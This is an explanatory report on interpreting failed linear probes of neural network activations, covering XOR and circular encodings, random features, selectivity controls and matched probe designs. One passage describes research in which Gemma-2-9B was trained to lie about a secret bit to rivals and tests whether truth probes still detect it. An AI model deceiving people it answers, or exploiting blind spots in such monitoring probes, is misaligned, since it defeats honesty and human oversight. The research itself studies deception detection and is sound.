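# When a linear probe finds nothing: concepts encoded nonlinearly or across many dimensions

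## What a linear probe measures and what a null result can mean

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out whether they carry information about some concept, such as the tense of a verb, the latitude of a city, or whether a statement is true. Training the probe does not change the network. Probes take little compute to train and work for a wide range of concepts, so they have become a standard tool in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work.

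A linear probe's success has a fairly settled meaning, with some caveats below, but its failure is harder to interpret. The concept may be absent from the network, the network may store it in a form that no weighted sum of activations recovers, or the experimenter may have probed for the wrong thing. The difference matters when someone uses a failed probe as evidence, for instance that a language model holds no internal record of whether its own answer is true.

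### Training and scoring a probe

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each layer it holds one list of numbers per token, the activation vector, usually a few thousand numbers long. Each layer reads the vector and adds to it:

$$h^{\ell} = h^{\ell-1} + a^{\ell} + m^{\ell}$$

Here $h^{\ell}$ is the activation vector after layer $\ell$. The term $a^{\ell}$ is the output of the layer's attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and $m^{\ell}$ is the output of its feed-forward step, which works on one token at a time. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and most probes take their input from it.

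To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model, records the activation vector $h$ at a chosen layer and token, and fits a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the score $w \cdot h + b$ predicts the label. For a yes-or-no concept, researchers usually use logistic regression, which converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. A concept with several classes gets one list of weights per class. For a quantity, such as the frequency of a word, the score itself is the prediction. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) train probes for both categories and quantities on the residual stream, after subtracting the average activation vector.

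Suppose, for a toy example, that activation vectors had only two numbers, that the concept was past tense, and that training had produced the weights (1.5, 0.5) and the constant −1. Four verbs that played no part in the training might then come out like this:

| Verb | Past tense? | Activation vector | Score | Probability of "past" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walked | yes | (2, −1) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| sang | yes | (1, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0.65 |
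| sings | no | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| walks | no | (0, 1) | −0.5 | 0.38 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers. If every probability above one half counts as "past", the probe gets three of the four verbs right and misclassifies "sings". AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so it depends only on the ranking and not on the cut-off. Here both past-tense verbs score higher than both of the others, so the AUROC is 1.0, the maximum. Guessing gives 0.5. When a probe predicts a quantity, the usual measure is $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always answering with the average.

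The probe has to be tested on verbs it wasn't trained on. With thousands of weights and a few hundred examples, a linear probe can usually fit its training data perfectly whatever the labels are, so only its score on held-out data is informative. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which looks for signs of reasoning errors inside models, follows a typical procedure. It fits a separate logistic regression at every layer and scores each by five-fold cross-validation (training on four fifths of the data, testing on the remaining fifth, and repeating until each fifth has been the test set), then keeps the layer with the highest average AUROC. A null result is a held-out score no better than chance, or no better than some stated control.

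### The linear representation hypothesis

The usual reason for expecting a weighted sum to be enough is the linear representation hypothesis. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch describe it as the idea that high-level concepts correspond to directions in the space of activation vectors. They connect it both to measuring a concept with a linear probe and to changing a model's behaviour by intervening along the concept's direction.

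In its strong form the hypothesis covers everything: every concept that a network uses is one direction, and the value of the concept is the position along it. A weaker form allows each concept a linear subspace of any dimension, a line for one, a plane or some larger flat slice for another. Wang and colleagues state the hypothesis in this way, and their probes show what it means in practice. From a probe with $C$ classes they derive a subspace of $C-1$ dimensions, so a ten-way classification of words picks out nine directions jointly. (The word "weak" has a second use. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, give it to the claim that *some* concepts are directions, which they regard as nearly impossible to falsify.)

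If the strong form held without exception, a null result from a competent linear probe would be good evidence that the concept is absent, because the model would have no other way to encode it. This doesn't follow under the subspace form, because a concept can lie in a plane but be arranged so that no weighted sum gives the label the researcher wants.

The strong form of the hypothesis fails as a universal claim, since Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, but it remains a good guess for many individual concepts. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) collects successes with linear readouts, calls their effectiveness surprising, and notes that they do not explain why deep nonlinear networks should be so easy to read. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that mentioned the hypothesis by name up to December 2025, 447 of them from that year, and found that a substantial fraction used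 it as a working assumption to justify linear tools. The assumption also appears in definitions, as when *The Knowing-Saying Gap* describes linear decodability as the standard way to make precise the claim that a model has encoded a feature. Taken literally, that definition makes a linear null result mean "not encoded."

### What can produce a null result

A linear probe can fail for at least four reasons:

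- The network does not hold the concept.
- The network holds it in a form that the probe cannot read: as a nonlinear function of the activations, across several directions jointly, or as a relation between tokens.
- The labels do not match the variable that the network itself keeps track of.
- The data are too few, or come from the wrong layer, the wrong token or the wrong kind of text.

The rest of this report covers unreadable encodings and mismatched labels, but absence and bad data are rival explanations that are often hard to exclude. In Lee and colleagues' survey, the row for cases where nobody found a representation lists the relation between companies and their chief executives in two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B. The same study did find linear representations in those models for relations whose terms often occur together in text, such as country and capital. The null result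 alone doesn't show whether the models never learned who runs which company or learned it but stored it differently.

A linear probe can fail because its labels don match the way a network represents a concept. The best-known example is a network trained on the board game Othello. Linear probes predict the state of the board poorly when its pieces are labeled black and white, but almost perfectly when they are labeled "mine" and "yours". *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) constructed a related failure, in which two labels are identical on the training data but differ on the test data. In its game, a prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials the prescribed answer always equals the true bit, so a probe trained only on those trials cannot distinguish the two, even though they are always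 opposite on rival trials.

Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma-2-9B by reinforcement learning until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. A truth probe fitted to ally trials then scored an AUROC of 0.006 on the rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A naive reader might conclude that the model had learned to hide or discard the truth. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial, on activations from the same layer, scored 1.000. (Strictly, 0.006 is not a null result. A probe that ranks nearly every pair backwards carries as much information as one that ranks them correctly, and the open question is what the information is about.)

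Jayabahu notes two limits to the comparison. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and because the prompt contained the secret bit, the probe may have read a retained copy of the input. He also does not claim that label confusion explains the failures other groups have reported, such as an average score of 0.376 for truth probes on unfamiliar material after reinforcement learning. His result does establish that such a score alone cannot show that the activations no longer encode the truth.

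The same experiments show how taking data from the wrong place can produce a null result. In a variant where the model had to infer the bit instead of copying it, even the probe with the better training set stayed at chance through layer 16, so a researcher who sampled only early layers would have reported a null. The wording of prompts mattered too. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fourteen versions of a system prompt and refitted an ally-only probe for each. These probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials, while a single probe fitted on a reference prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all fourteen versions without refitting. For one version, both probes were perfect on held-out ally trials, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986.

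### Control labels and selectivity

Probes can also succeed for uninteresting reasons. A probe for parts of speech may simply memorise that "walk" goes with "verb", in which case its accuracy reflects word identity and has little to do with grammar. Hewitt and Liang proposed the standard check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) lays the recipe out in two steps: assign every distinct word a random tag, then relabel the whole corpus with those tags, so that "walk" carries the same meaningless tag wherever it occurs. A probe can learn these control labels only by memorising words. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

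$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on control labels}$$

A probe's success has something to do with the concept if its selectivity is high. When selectivity is low, we cannot tell whether the probe has exploited spurious features, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

Selectivity matters when choosing between linear and richer probes, because a richer probe can memorise more. On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks and more selective. On a harder task, predicting which words in a sentence depend on which, the small networks were more accurate, and redesigning them could make them more selective with little loss of accuracy. So a richer probe's extra accuracy sometimes reflects what the representation encodes rather than memorisation, but you can't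 tell when from accuracy alone.

The control has to match the shortcut it is meant to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching (copying a hidden state into another computation) will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with early states in a chain of reasoning than with late ones, so a probe could score well just by identifying a state's position. The study therefore used two sets of control labels. One set gave every state at a given position the same random label, and the other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using information beyond position.

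A control can also mislead in the other direction. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, about 20 points below its score on the real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the paper pointed the opposite way. The proposed explanation is that an activation vector that carries a word's identity also indirectly carries any label fixed to that word, even a random one. A small gap between real and control scores can therefore come from a rich representation, and counting it as a null result would be a mistake.

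### Decodable is not the same as used

Even a selective probe shows only that information is available, not that the network uses it. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial machinery, compared a linear probe with the model's own answers on the same items. The probe detected whether a fault was present with 83% accuracy and a selectivity of 0.34. The model's own answers were unreliable, and it tended to report a fault whether or not there was one.

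Researchers usually test whether a model uses what a probe reads by intervening on the activations and checking whether the output changes as predicted. In one version, described by Wang and colleagues, Elazar and colleagues removed the directions that a probe had found and measured how much the model's performance changed. Wang and colleagues instead measured how sensitive the model's training loss was to a concept's subspace, at 19 checkpoints in the training of two small Pythia models. For parts of speech in the larger model, this sensitivity, relative to its control, peaked early and then fell to a lower level, whereas probe scores generally kept rising or levelled off. A probe score is weak evidence of how much the network's predictions currently depend on what the probe reads.

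### From weak probes to "does not encode"

*Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is a recent, though imperfect, example of drawing the strong conclusion. Cheang, Chan and colleagues gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B prompts such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and sorted the completions into three groups: correct answers, wrong answers that drew on what the model associates with the subject (such as "Chicago"), and wrong answers detached from the subject. The paper calls the second group associated hallucinations.

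They then trained probes to separate correct answers from each kind of error, using 1,000 examples of each class for training and 200 for testing, and repeated this over five random splits. On LLaMA, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93 for detached errors but only 0.58 to 0.69 for associated errors. Interventions showed that the model produces associated errors through the same internal pathway as correct recall, and the activations for the two groups overlapped in two-dimensional plots. The paper concludes that language models "do not encode truthfulness in their internal states".

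There is a decent argument that associated errors leave no signal for a probe to find. If training has taught a model a false association as firmly as a true one, the model may contain nothing that marks it as false. But the evidence does not establish this. An AUROC of 0.69 is poor for a detector but better than chance, and better than the 0.49 scored by the paper's baseline, the probability the model gave its answer. Overlap in a plot, or in overall similarity, does not rule out a separating direction among thousands. The probe that read the final token also used only the last layer, whereas *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) found the strongest signal in blocks 13 to 18 of 32 in closely related models.

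Aiersilan's linear probes reached AUROCs between 0.904 and 1.000 on four other benchmarks, and small neural networks rarely improved on them by more than 0.01. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, that internal states carry truthfulness signals, some from the flow of information between question and answer and some from the answer alone. Neither result directly refutes Cheang and colleagues, because a high average score can hide poor detection of some kinds of error. About 84% of the LLaMA errors in their data were detached, so a detector could score well on such a mixture and still miss most of the errors that resemble real knowledge.

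## Which encodings a linear probe can and cannot read

Whether a linear probe can recover a concept depends on where the activation vectors for the concept's different values lie and on which label the probe is trained to predict. Examples with two-dimensional activation vectors are enough to show both, and the reader can check them by hand.

### The exclusive-or of two directions

Suppose a network records whether a sentence is negated and whether it is in the past tense along two separate directions, with +1 for yes and −1 for no. A linear probe can read either fact from a single coordinate. The exclusive-or (XOR) of the two facts is "yes" when exactly one of them holds.

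| Negated? | Past tense? | Activation vector | XOR | Product of the coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | (1, 1) | no | 1 |
| yes | no | (1, −1) | yes | −1 |
| no | yes | (−1, 1) | yes | −1 |
| no | no | (−1, −1) | no | 1 |

No weighted sum classifies all four vectors correctly. The two "yes" vectors add up to (0, 0), and so do the two "no" vectors, so each pair's scores add up to $2b$, where $b$ is the probe's constant. A perfect probe would need the "yes" total to be positive and the "no" total to be negative, which is impossible because the totals are equal.

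A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations of the two facts correctly, for example by answering "yes" whenever at least one fact holds. Logistic regression on balanced data doesn't find even this solution, because neither coordinate correlates with the label. Its best fit has zero weights and gives every sentence a probability of one half.

The product of the coordinates, however, is −1 for every "yes" and +1 for every "no", so a probe that can multiply them reads the XOR perfectly from the same activations. It's debatable whether this network "has" the XOR, since it holds the XOR's two inputs but may never combine them. But its activations do carry information about the XOR, even though the linear probe found none.

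### A cyclic variable on a circle

Now suppose a network places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle, with day $k$ (Monday is 0, Sunday is 6) at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

Real language models contain weekday circles like this, according to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024).

A linear classifier with one list of weights per day identifies the day perfectly. If each day's weights are its own position on the circle, the correct day scores 1 and no other day scores more than about 0.62.

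If the researcher instead asks a linear regression for the day's number, the best possible fit gives these predictions:

| Day | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Best linear prediction | 2.00 | 0.75 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 4.80 | 5.25 | 4.00 |
| Odd number? | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |

The $R^2$ is 0.66. Most of the error comes from Monday and Sunday, which are neighbours on the circle but six apart as numbers.

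A linear probe does worse on the odd-or-even label in the last row. A straight line cuts a circle into two arcs, so the days that the probe marks "yes" have to be next to each other. It can label at most five of the seven days correctly, only one more than it would get by always answering "no". It would score perfectly on a weekend label, because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours. The same encoding can therefore produce a perfect score, a middling one or a near-null one, depending on the label.

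Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, found the wrap-around problem when they probed DINOv3, a pretrained vision model, for the colours of cartoon faces. Despite a high correlation of 0.93 with the true values, the predictions for skin hue deviated from them at both ends of the range, because hue is circular and a weighted sum cannot represent the jump from 1 back to 0.

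### A value stored as distance from the origin

A network could also store a yes-or-no value in the length of the activation vector. For example, four "no" examples might lie at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and four "yes" examples three times as far from the origin in the same directions. The sum of the squared coordinates is 1 for every "no" and 9 for every "yes", so a quadratic probe can classify all eight correctly.

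Along any single direction, both groups spread symmetrically around zero, so a linear probe's AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever its weights. Its accuracy can be higher, since a line that cuts off two neighbouring outer points classifies six of the eight points correctly, though logistic regression would again settle on zero weights. The probe fails because the examples lie in different directions from the origin. If they all lay on the same ray, distance from the origin would be position along a line, and a linear probe could read it.

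### Why extra dimensions help

All of these failures go away if the network adds the right coordinates. With the product of the first two coordinates as a third, the four XOR points become the corners of a tetrahedron, and a plane can separate any subset of them from the rest. For the seven days, six dimensions are enough to make every possible label readable. The network could, for instance, add two more circles, with the week going around one twice as fast as on the original circle and around the other three times as fast.

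Neural networks produce extra coordinates all the time, because each layer applies nonlinear functions to many different weighted sums. They don't need to learn anything to do so. Kutluozen and colleagues restate a classical result about random features, that is, features computed by nonlinear functions with randomly drawn settings that nobody trains. Suppose a network has $d$ of them, and a researcher wants to read off $k$ quantities with a mean squared error of at most $\epsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, some linear readout achieves this as long as

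$$d \ \ge\ \frac{k K^2 R^2}{\epsilon\,\delta}.$$

Here $K$ is an upper limit on the size of each feature, and $R$ measures how irregular the target quantities are relative to these features. $R$ is smaller for a target that varies gently than for one that flips back and forth.

The proof treats the target as an average over infinitely many random features, each with its own weight. A network of width $d$ supplies a random sample of $d$ of them, and the squared error of a sample average shrinks in proportion to $1/d$. For a single target with $K = 1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula asks for 200 features if $R$ is 1 and 20,000 if $R$ is 10. (It gives a sufficient width. Fewer may do.)

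The result weakens the evidence from successful linear probes. If a wide enough network makes almost any smooth function of its input linearly readable, a high probe score may reflect only the network's width.

### Testing the random-features argument

Kutluozen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with known ground truth. They drew pairs of numbers from a square, turned each pair into 256 random cosine features, and passed those through a two-layer network. They left one version of the network at its random initial weights and trained another, jointly with a linear readout, to recover the original two numbers.

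A linear probe's $R^2$ on the untrained network rose steadily with width, reaching about 1 at a width of roughly 100. At that width and above, one could not tell a trained network from an untrained one by the probe's score.

A regression in the opposite direction did separate them. The reverse $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the activations that a linear function of the two original numbers can predict. If an activation vector has 100 numbers, where the first is the concept and the other 99 vary just as much for unrelated reasons, the ordinary, forward $R^2$ is 1, because a probe can pick out the first number and ignore the rest. The reverse $R^2$ is only 0.01, because the concept predicts just one of the 100 numbers.

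In the simulation, the reverse $R^2$ levelled off near 0.2 for untrained networks. At a width of 1,024, it was 0.99 for networks trained with a strong penalty on large weights and 0.78 for networks trained without one. The forward $R^2$ was 1.000 in both trained cases.

The next experiment used pretrained vision models and cartoon scenes with four people and two animals placed at controlled positions. Probes were trained to predict these positions, and each pretrained model was compared with an untrained copy.

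| Model | Length of activation vector | Forward $R^2$, untrained | Forward $R^2$, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-S/16 | 384 | 0.45 | 0.86 |
| DINOv3-B/16 | 768 | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| DINOv3-L/16 | 1,024 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The untrained scores rise with width, as the theory predicts, and the untrained ResNet-50 slightly beats the pretrained one. Width alone doesn't determine the scores, since three other untrained transformers with 768 numbers scored between 0.45 and 0.58. At the transformers' widths, training still makes a clear difference. The difference is clearer in the reverse $R^2$, which is 0.19 for the pretrained DINOv3-B/16 and 0.02 for its untrained copy.

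Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that pretrained models fall between a random feature map and a representation whose main directions encode the probed quantities.

Randomised language models give a similar result. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) kept a model's trained word embeddings but randomised the transformer blocks above them. A linear readout of spatial information still reached an $R^2$ of about 0.38 at the last layer. The fully pretrained model did clearly better, so it had learned something beyond what the embeddings held, but comparing it only with guessing would have greatly overstated how much. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) guards against the same mistake in its study of a small transformer. It reports an $R^2$ of 1.00 for one quantity from the closed-form solution to the model's task, and plots the scores from matched untrained networks alongside those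 from the trained ones.

### Exclusive-ors in language models

The XOR example above used a network with no spare dimensions. Large language models have thousands, and the researcher Rohin Shah suggested that they often store XORs in linear form. Later layers could then read any yes-or-no function of $a$ and $b$ with a weighted sum, provided that $a$, $b$ and their XOR lie on three separate directions. A reply to Sam Marks's *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?* (2024) points out that in two dimensions at most 14 of the 16 such functions can be read this way, however the network arranges the four combinations of $a$ and $b$.

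Marks set out to refute the suggestion, which he thought "absolutely bonkers", but his results supported it. He took true and false statements about the locations of cities, along with their negations, and put "Alice:" in front of half of them and "Bob:" in front of the rest. He then probed layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B at the full stop that ends each statement. One target was the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains the word not", which he chose because the model has no obvious use for it. Linear probes read this XOR with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements, as they did the XOR of every other pair of features he tried.

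If such XORs are everywhere, it is surprising that linear probes ever work on new kinds of text. When a probe for $a$ is trained on data where $b$ is always false, $a$ and $a$ XOR $b$ are equal on every example, so the training data doesn't distinguish them. If both directions are equally strong, the probe relies on them equally. On data where $b$ is true, the two contributions cancel and accuracy drops to 50%. Jayabahu's secret-bit game has the same structure, because its prescribed answer is the XOR of the true bit and whether the listener is a rival.

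Probes probably still generalize because the XOR directions are weaker. Suppose the signal for $a$ has strength 2, the signal for the XOR has strength 1, and the probe weights them in proportion. A positive example then scores $2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1 = 5$ in training and $2 \times 2 - 1 \times 1 = 3$ on the new data, so the probe still classifies it correctly. Marks's plots are consistent with this explanation. "Contains not" and "starts with Alice" lay along the first and third principal components (the directions of greatest variation, in order), while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth onwards.

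It is less clear why the XORs are there. Marks suspected that a probe adds up faint signals from many other features, each slightly correlated with some combination of $a$ and $b$. One reply proposed that a network computes $a$ slightly differently when $b$ is present, and that a probe can pick up this systematic difference.

*Compressed Computation* (2025) gives a more concrete account, using a toy network for computing the AND of pairs of inputs. The neurons that compute the AND also make the XOR linearly readable, though nobody trained the network to produce it. Reading the XOR takes weights about 2.4 times as large overall as reading one of the original inputs. Standard probe training penalises large weights, so a probe that could use either signal will tend to favour the original input.

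The finding may also be less general than Marks's first results suggested. When he shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B, probes could still read the individual words, but they scored no higher on the XOR than the 75% an "or" probe would get, so a wide network with random weights was not enough to produce the finding. Someone else ran a similar experiment on a different model, pairing the Alice prefix with the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and reported with low confidence that the probe also scored no higher than 75%. In Pythia-70m, a much smaller model, another reader found scores above 75% only at the last layer of one training checkpoint.

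### Does a wide representation make a null more telling?

A failed linear probe does not by itself show that a concept is absent. Even if a model's activations carry useless combinations of features in linear form, the model may encode a concept it actually computes in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

A linear probe that scores at chance can be some evidence that a model doesn't track a concept. If the concept is a simple function of a few prominent features of the text, and the probe is trained on a middle layer of a large model with thousands of balanced examples, a model that tracked the concept would be unlikely to produce that score. But inferring that the concept is absent depends on two doubtful assumptions: that nearly all the concepts a model tracks are linearly readable, and that the probe will find any linear readout that exists.

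One reader of Marks's post proved that an activation vector needs on the order of $2^{n/2}$ dimensions for every XOR combination of $n$ independent features to be linearly readable. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, which is too few for 25 features. Any large model must therefore leave most high-order combinations linearly unreadable.

Passing information through a wide nonlinear network does not reliably make it easier to read. In the cartoon scenes, a linear probe predicted positions with an $R^2$ of 0.995 from the shrunken raw pixels, but only 0.66 from the untrained DINOv3-B/16. The random-features result also gives little reason to expect success on irregular targets. Whether a city lies in a given country, for example, is closer to a lookup table than to a smooth function of the text. In Marks's shuffled model, probes could not read whether the statements were true.

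The theorem guarantees that good readout weights exist, but a researcher has to estimate them from limited data, usually with a penalty on large weights. Kutluozen and colleagues first probed the untrained DINOv3-B/16 with a penalty fixed in advance and got an $R^2$ of 0.33. When they chose the penalty by cross-validation instead, the score doubled to the 0.66 in the table above. Untrained features have 14 to 29 times less total variance than pretrained ones, so the fixed penalty affected them much more.

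A small calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose a quantity lies exactly along one direction, but the activations vary very little in that direction, with variance $s^2$. Ridge regression, which adds $\alpha$ times the squared weights to the error it minimises, shrinks the predictions from $n$ examples by the factor

$$\frac{n s^2}{n s^2 + \alpha}.$$

With 5,000 examples and a variance of 0.00001, the $R^2$ is 0.09 at $\alpha = 1$ and above 0.999 at $\alpha = 0.001$. A researcher who used only $\alpha = 1$ could easily report a null result for a concept that the network stores perfectly linearly. The XORs in language models are the kind of signal a probe could miss this way, because their directions are weaker.

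Too few examples can have the same effect even without a penalty. Suppose the activations have 4,000 directions of equal variance, one of which is the concept, and there is no noise. A probe that fits 400 examples exactly with the smallest possible weights will reach an $R^2$ of only about 0.10 on new data. In this idealised case, the score is the number of examples divided by the number of directions. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes prominent concepts easier to find and faint ones harder. Kutluozen and colleagues mention a further difficulty, superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. Even if every feature has its own direction, the overlap between directions can make a linear probe fail.

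Training can also remove the spare dimensions on which the argument depends. In the simulation, the network trained with a strong weight penalty had 99.57% of its variance in two directions, and its activations formed a nearly flat copy of the original square. Such a network represents both numbers almost perfectly, but determining whether they have the same sign from a flat square is the XOR problem again. A linear probe would have only the remaining 0.43% of the variance to work with. This follows from the geometry; Kutluozen and colleagues did not report probing for it. A linear probe's null result for a combination of variables may therefore be least informative when the network represents a few variables, including those, very cleanly.

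Their two-face experiment shows how hard such a result is to interpret in a real model. When a picture contained one face, linear probes on the pretrained DINOv3-B/16 recovered its position and the geometry of its eyes and mouth with correlations of at least 0.98. When it contained two, and the probes had to predict the properties of the left and right faces separately, $R^2$ stayed below about 0.45 for every property. The activations may have lost the information about which features belonged to which face, or they may have encoded it in a form that a weighted sum of a single activation vector cannot recover.

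## Matching a probe to what later layers can compute

When a linear probe fails, a researcher can try a more powerful one, but the number of possible probes is unlimited. One way to narrow the choice is to work out what later layers could compute from the same activations. The linear probe's null result is misleading if a later layer can extract the concept. If none can, the concept cannot affect the output through those activations, even if a more powerful probe can recover it.

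### What each part of a transformer can extract

A neuron takes a weighted sum of the activation vector, adds a constant and applies a threshold:

$$\max(0,\ w\cdot h + b).$$

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that a neuron has no advantage over a linear probe if the neuron's output never falls as the weighted sum of its inputs rises. If such a neuron is active whenever a feature is present and inactive whenever it is absent, its weighted sum already separates the two cases. The model's output layer, which scores every possible next token, also uses weighted sums, so an ordinary linear probe is the matching probe for both the neuron and the output layer.

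A feed-forward layer (often called an MLP) adds up the outputs of many neurons, and two neurons are enough for the XOR that defeats a linear probe. With the two facts coded as +1 or −1 in the coordinates $x_1$ and $x_2$,

$$\max(0,\ x_1+x_2) + \max(0,\ -x_1-x_2) - 1 = x_1x_2$$

for all four combinations. The matched probe is a neural network with one hidden layer, strictly speaking one as wide as the model's own. Such layers are powerful. Eight neurons can compute whether an even number of eight facts hold. Many recent models, including the Llama family, use gated neurons, which multiply one weighted sum by a nonlinear function of another, and two of those can compute a product exactly.

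An attention head compares two tokens. It multiplies one token's activation vector by a key matrix $K$ and the other's by a query matrix $Q$, then takes the dot product:

$$\alpha_{ij} = (K h_i)\cdot(Q h_j) = h_i^\top K^\top Q\, h_j.$$

The attention score is a bilinear form, a weighted sum of products that each take one number from each token's vector. Suppose a network codes singular as +1 and plural as −1 along some direction. If $K$ reads that direction at the subject and $Q$ reads it at the verb, the score is +1 when the two words agree in number and −1 when they don't. A linear probe cannot compute this XOR even if it receives both vectors. The head then uses the scores to average a linear function of the tokens' vectors. A bilinear probe therefore matches how the head computes where to attend, while a linear probe matches how it computes the content it takes from those tokens.

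Most transformers also rescale each activation vector to a standard length before a layer processes it, so a matched probe should take the rescaled vector as input. If a network stored a value only in the vector's length, a quadratic probe on the raw activations would detect it, even though rescaling would remove it before the next layer could use it.

### The architectural bottleneck principle

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2022) turned this kind of matching into a rule. A probe meant to estimate how much information a component could extract from its input should have the same architecture as that component. The rule determines how complex the probe should be, which researchers had long disagreed about. Some wanted simple probes that could not learn the task by themselves, and others wanted complex ones that would miss nothing.

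They applied it to syntax. A dependency tree links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "the old dog barked", "old" depends on "dog" and "dog" depends on "barked". Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that read several tokens at once, so Pimentel and colleagues built an attentional probe, a new head with its own $K$ and $Q$ matrices. Its attention weights $w_{ij}$ rate the possible links between words, and the probability of a whole tree is

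$$q(\text{tree}) = \frac{\prod_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{tree}} w_{ij}}{\sum_{\text{all trees}}\ \prod_{(i,j)} w_{ij}}.$$

A classical theorem about counting trees makes the sum in the denominator quick to compute. Training adjusts $K$ and $Q$ until the correct trees become probable.

The study reports its results in bits, following the usable-information theory of probing. The tree of an average English sentence carries 31.2 bits, as estimated with a deep neural network. The attentional probe extracted 28.0 bits from BERT's best layer (90%), 27.7 from ALBERT's (89%) and 25.5 from RoBERTa's (82%). The pattern was the same in Basque, Tamil and Turkish, but not for an untrained transformer with BERT's architecture.

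A restricted version of the probe, in which $K$ and $Q$ had to be equal as in earlier work on syntax, recovered only 23 bits in English. A probe slightly weaker than the model's own component can therefore miss information that the component could read.

A head with the right weights could extract the 28 bits, but BERT's actual heads may have different weights. When Pimentel and colleagues put BERT's own attention weights into the formula, no head produced anything close to the syntax trees. Different heads may cover different kinds of link, or BERT may not use the trees in this form at all. Pimentel and colleagues don't determine which explanation is right.

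An upper bound like this is more useful for interpreting a failure. If a well-trained attentional probe found no syntax at some layer, then no single head reading that layer could be attending based on syntax, because the probe can compute anything a head can.

### Polynomial probes

Matching a whole feed-forward layer is less practical because it has thousands of neurons. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) derives a more compact family of probes by requiring that a probe's output not depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

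Their argument starts at the output layer. Suppose a network has final activation vector $h$ and output scores $\Lambda h$. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $h$ with $Ah$ and $\Lambda$ with $\Lambda A^{-1}$ leaves every score the same. Adding a constant vector to $h$ also leaves the scores the same if the output layer's constants shift to compensate. Lee and Kondor prove the converse, that under fairly mild conditions, if two networks always give identical output scores, their final activations are related by an affine change of coordinates, $h \mapsto Ah + b$. The particular coordinates a network ends up with are therefore arbitrary, so if a family of probes contains some function of $h$, it should also contain the same function of $Ah + b$.

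They also limit the family's size by requiring it to consist of all weighted sums of some finite list of functions. Only polynomials up to a fixed degree meet both requirements. A single variable is enough to see why. Shifting or stretching $x^2$ and multiplying out gives only $x^2$, $x$ and a constant. Shifting the threshold function $\max(0, x)$ moves its kink, and no finite list of functions covers every position. Shifting the sine function requires only two functions, because $\sin(x+b)$ is a weighted sum of $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, but stretching it produces $\sin 2x$, $\sin 3x$ and so on without end.

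Polynomials of degree 1 are the linear probes. Degree 2 gives the full quadratic probe, with a weight for every product of two coordinates. A rank-1 quadratic probe keeps a single product of two learned weighted sums, along with a linear part:

$$(u\cdot h + a)(v\cdot h + b) + w\cdot h + c.$$

For the XOR, $u$ picks out one fact and $v$ the other.

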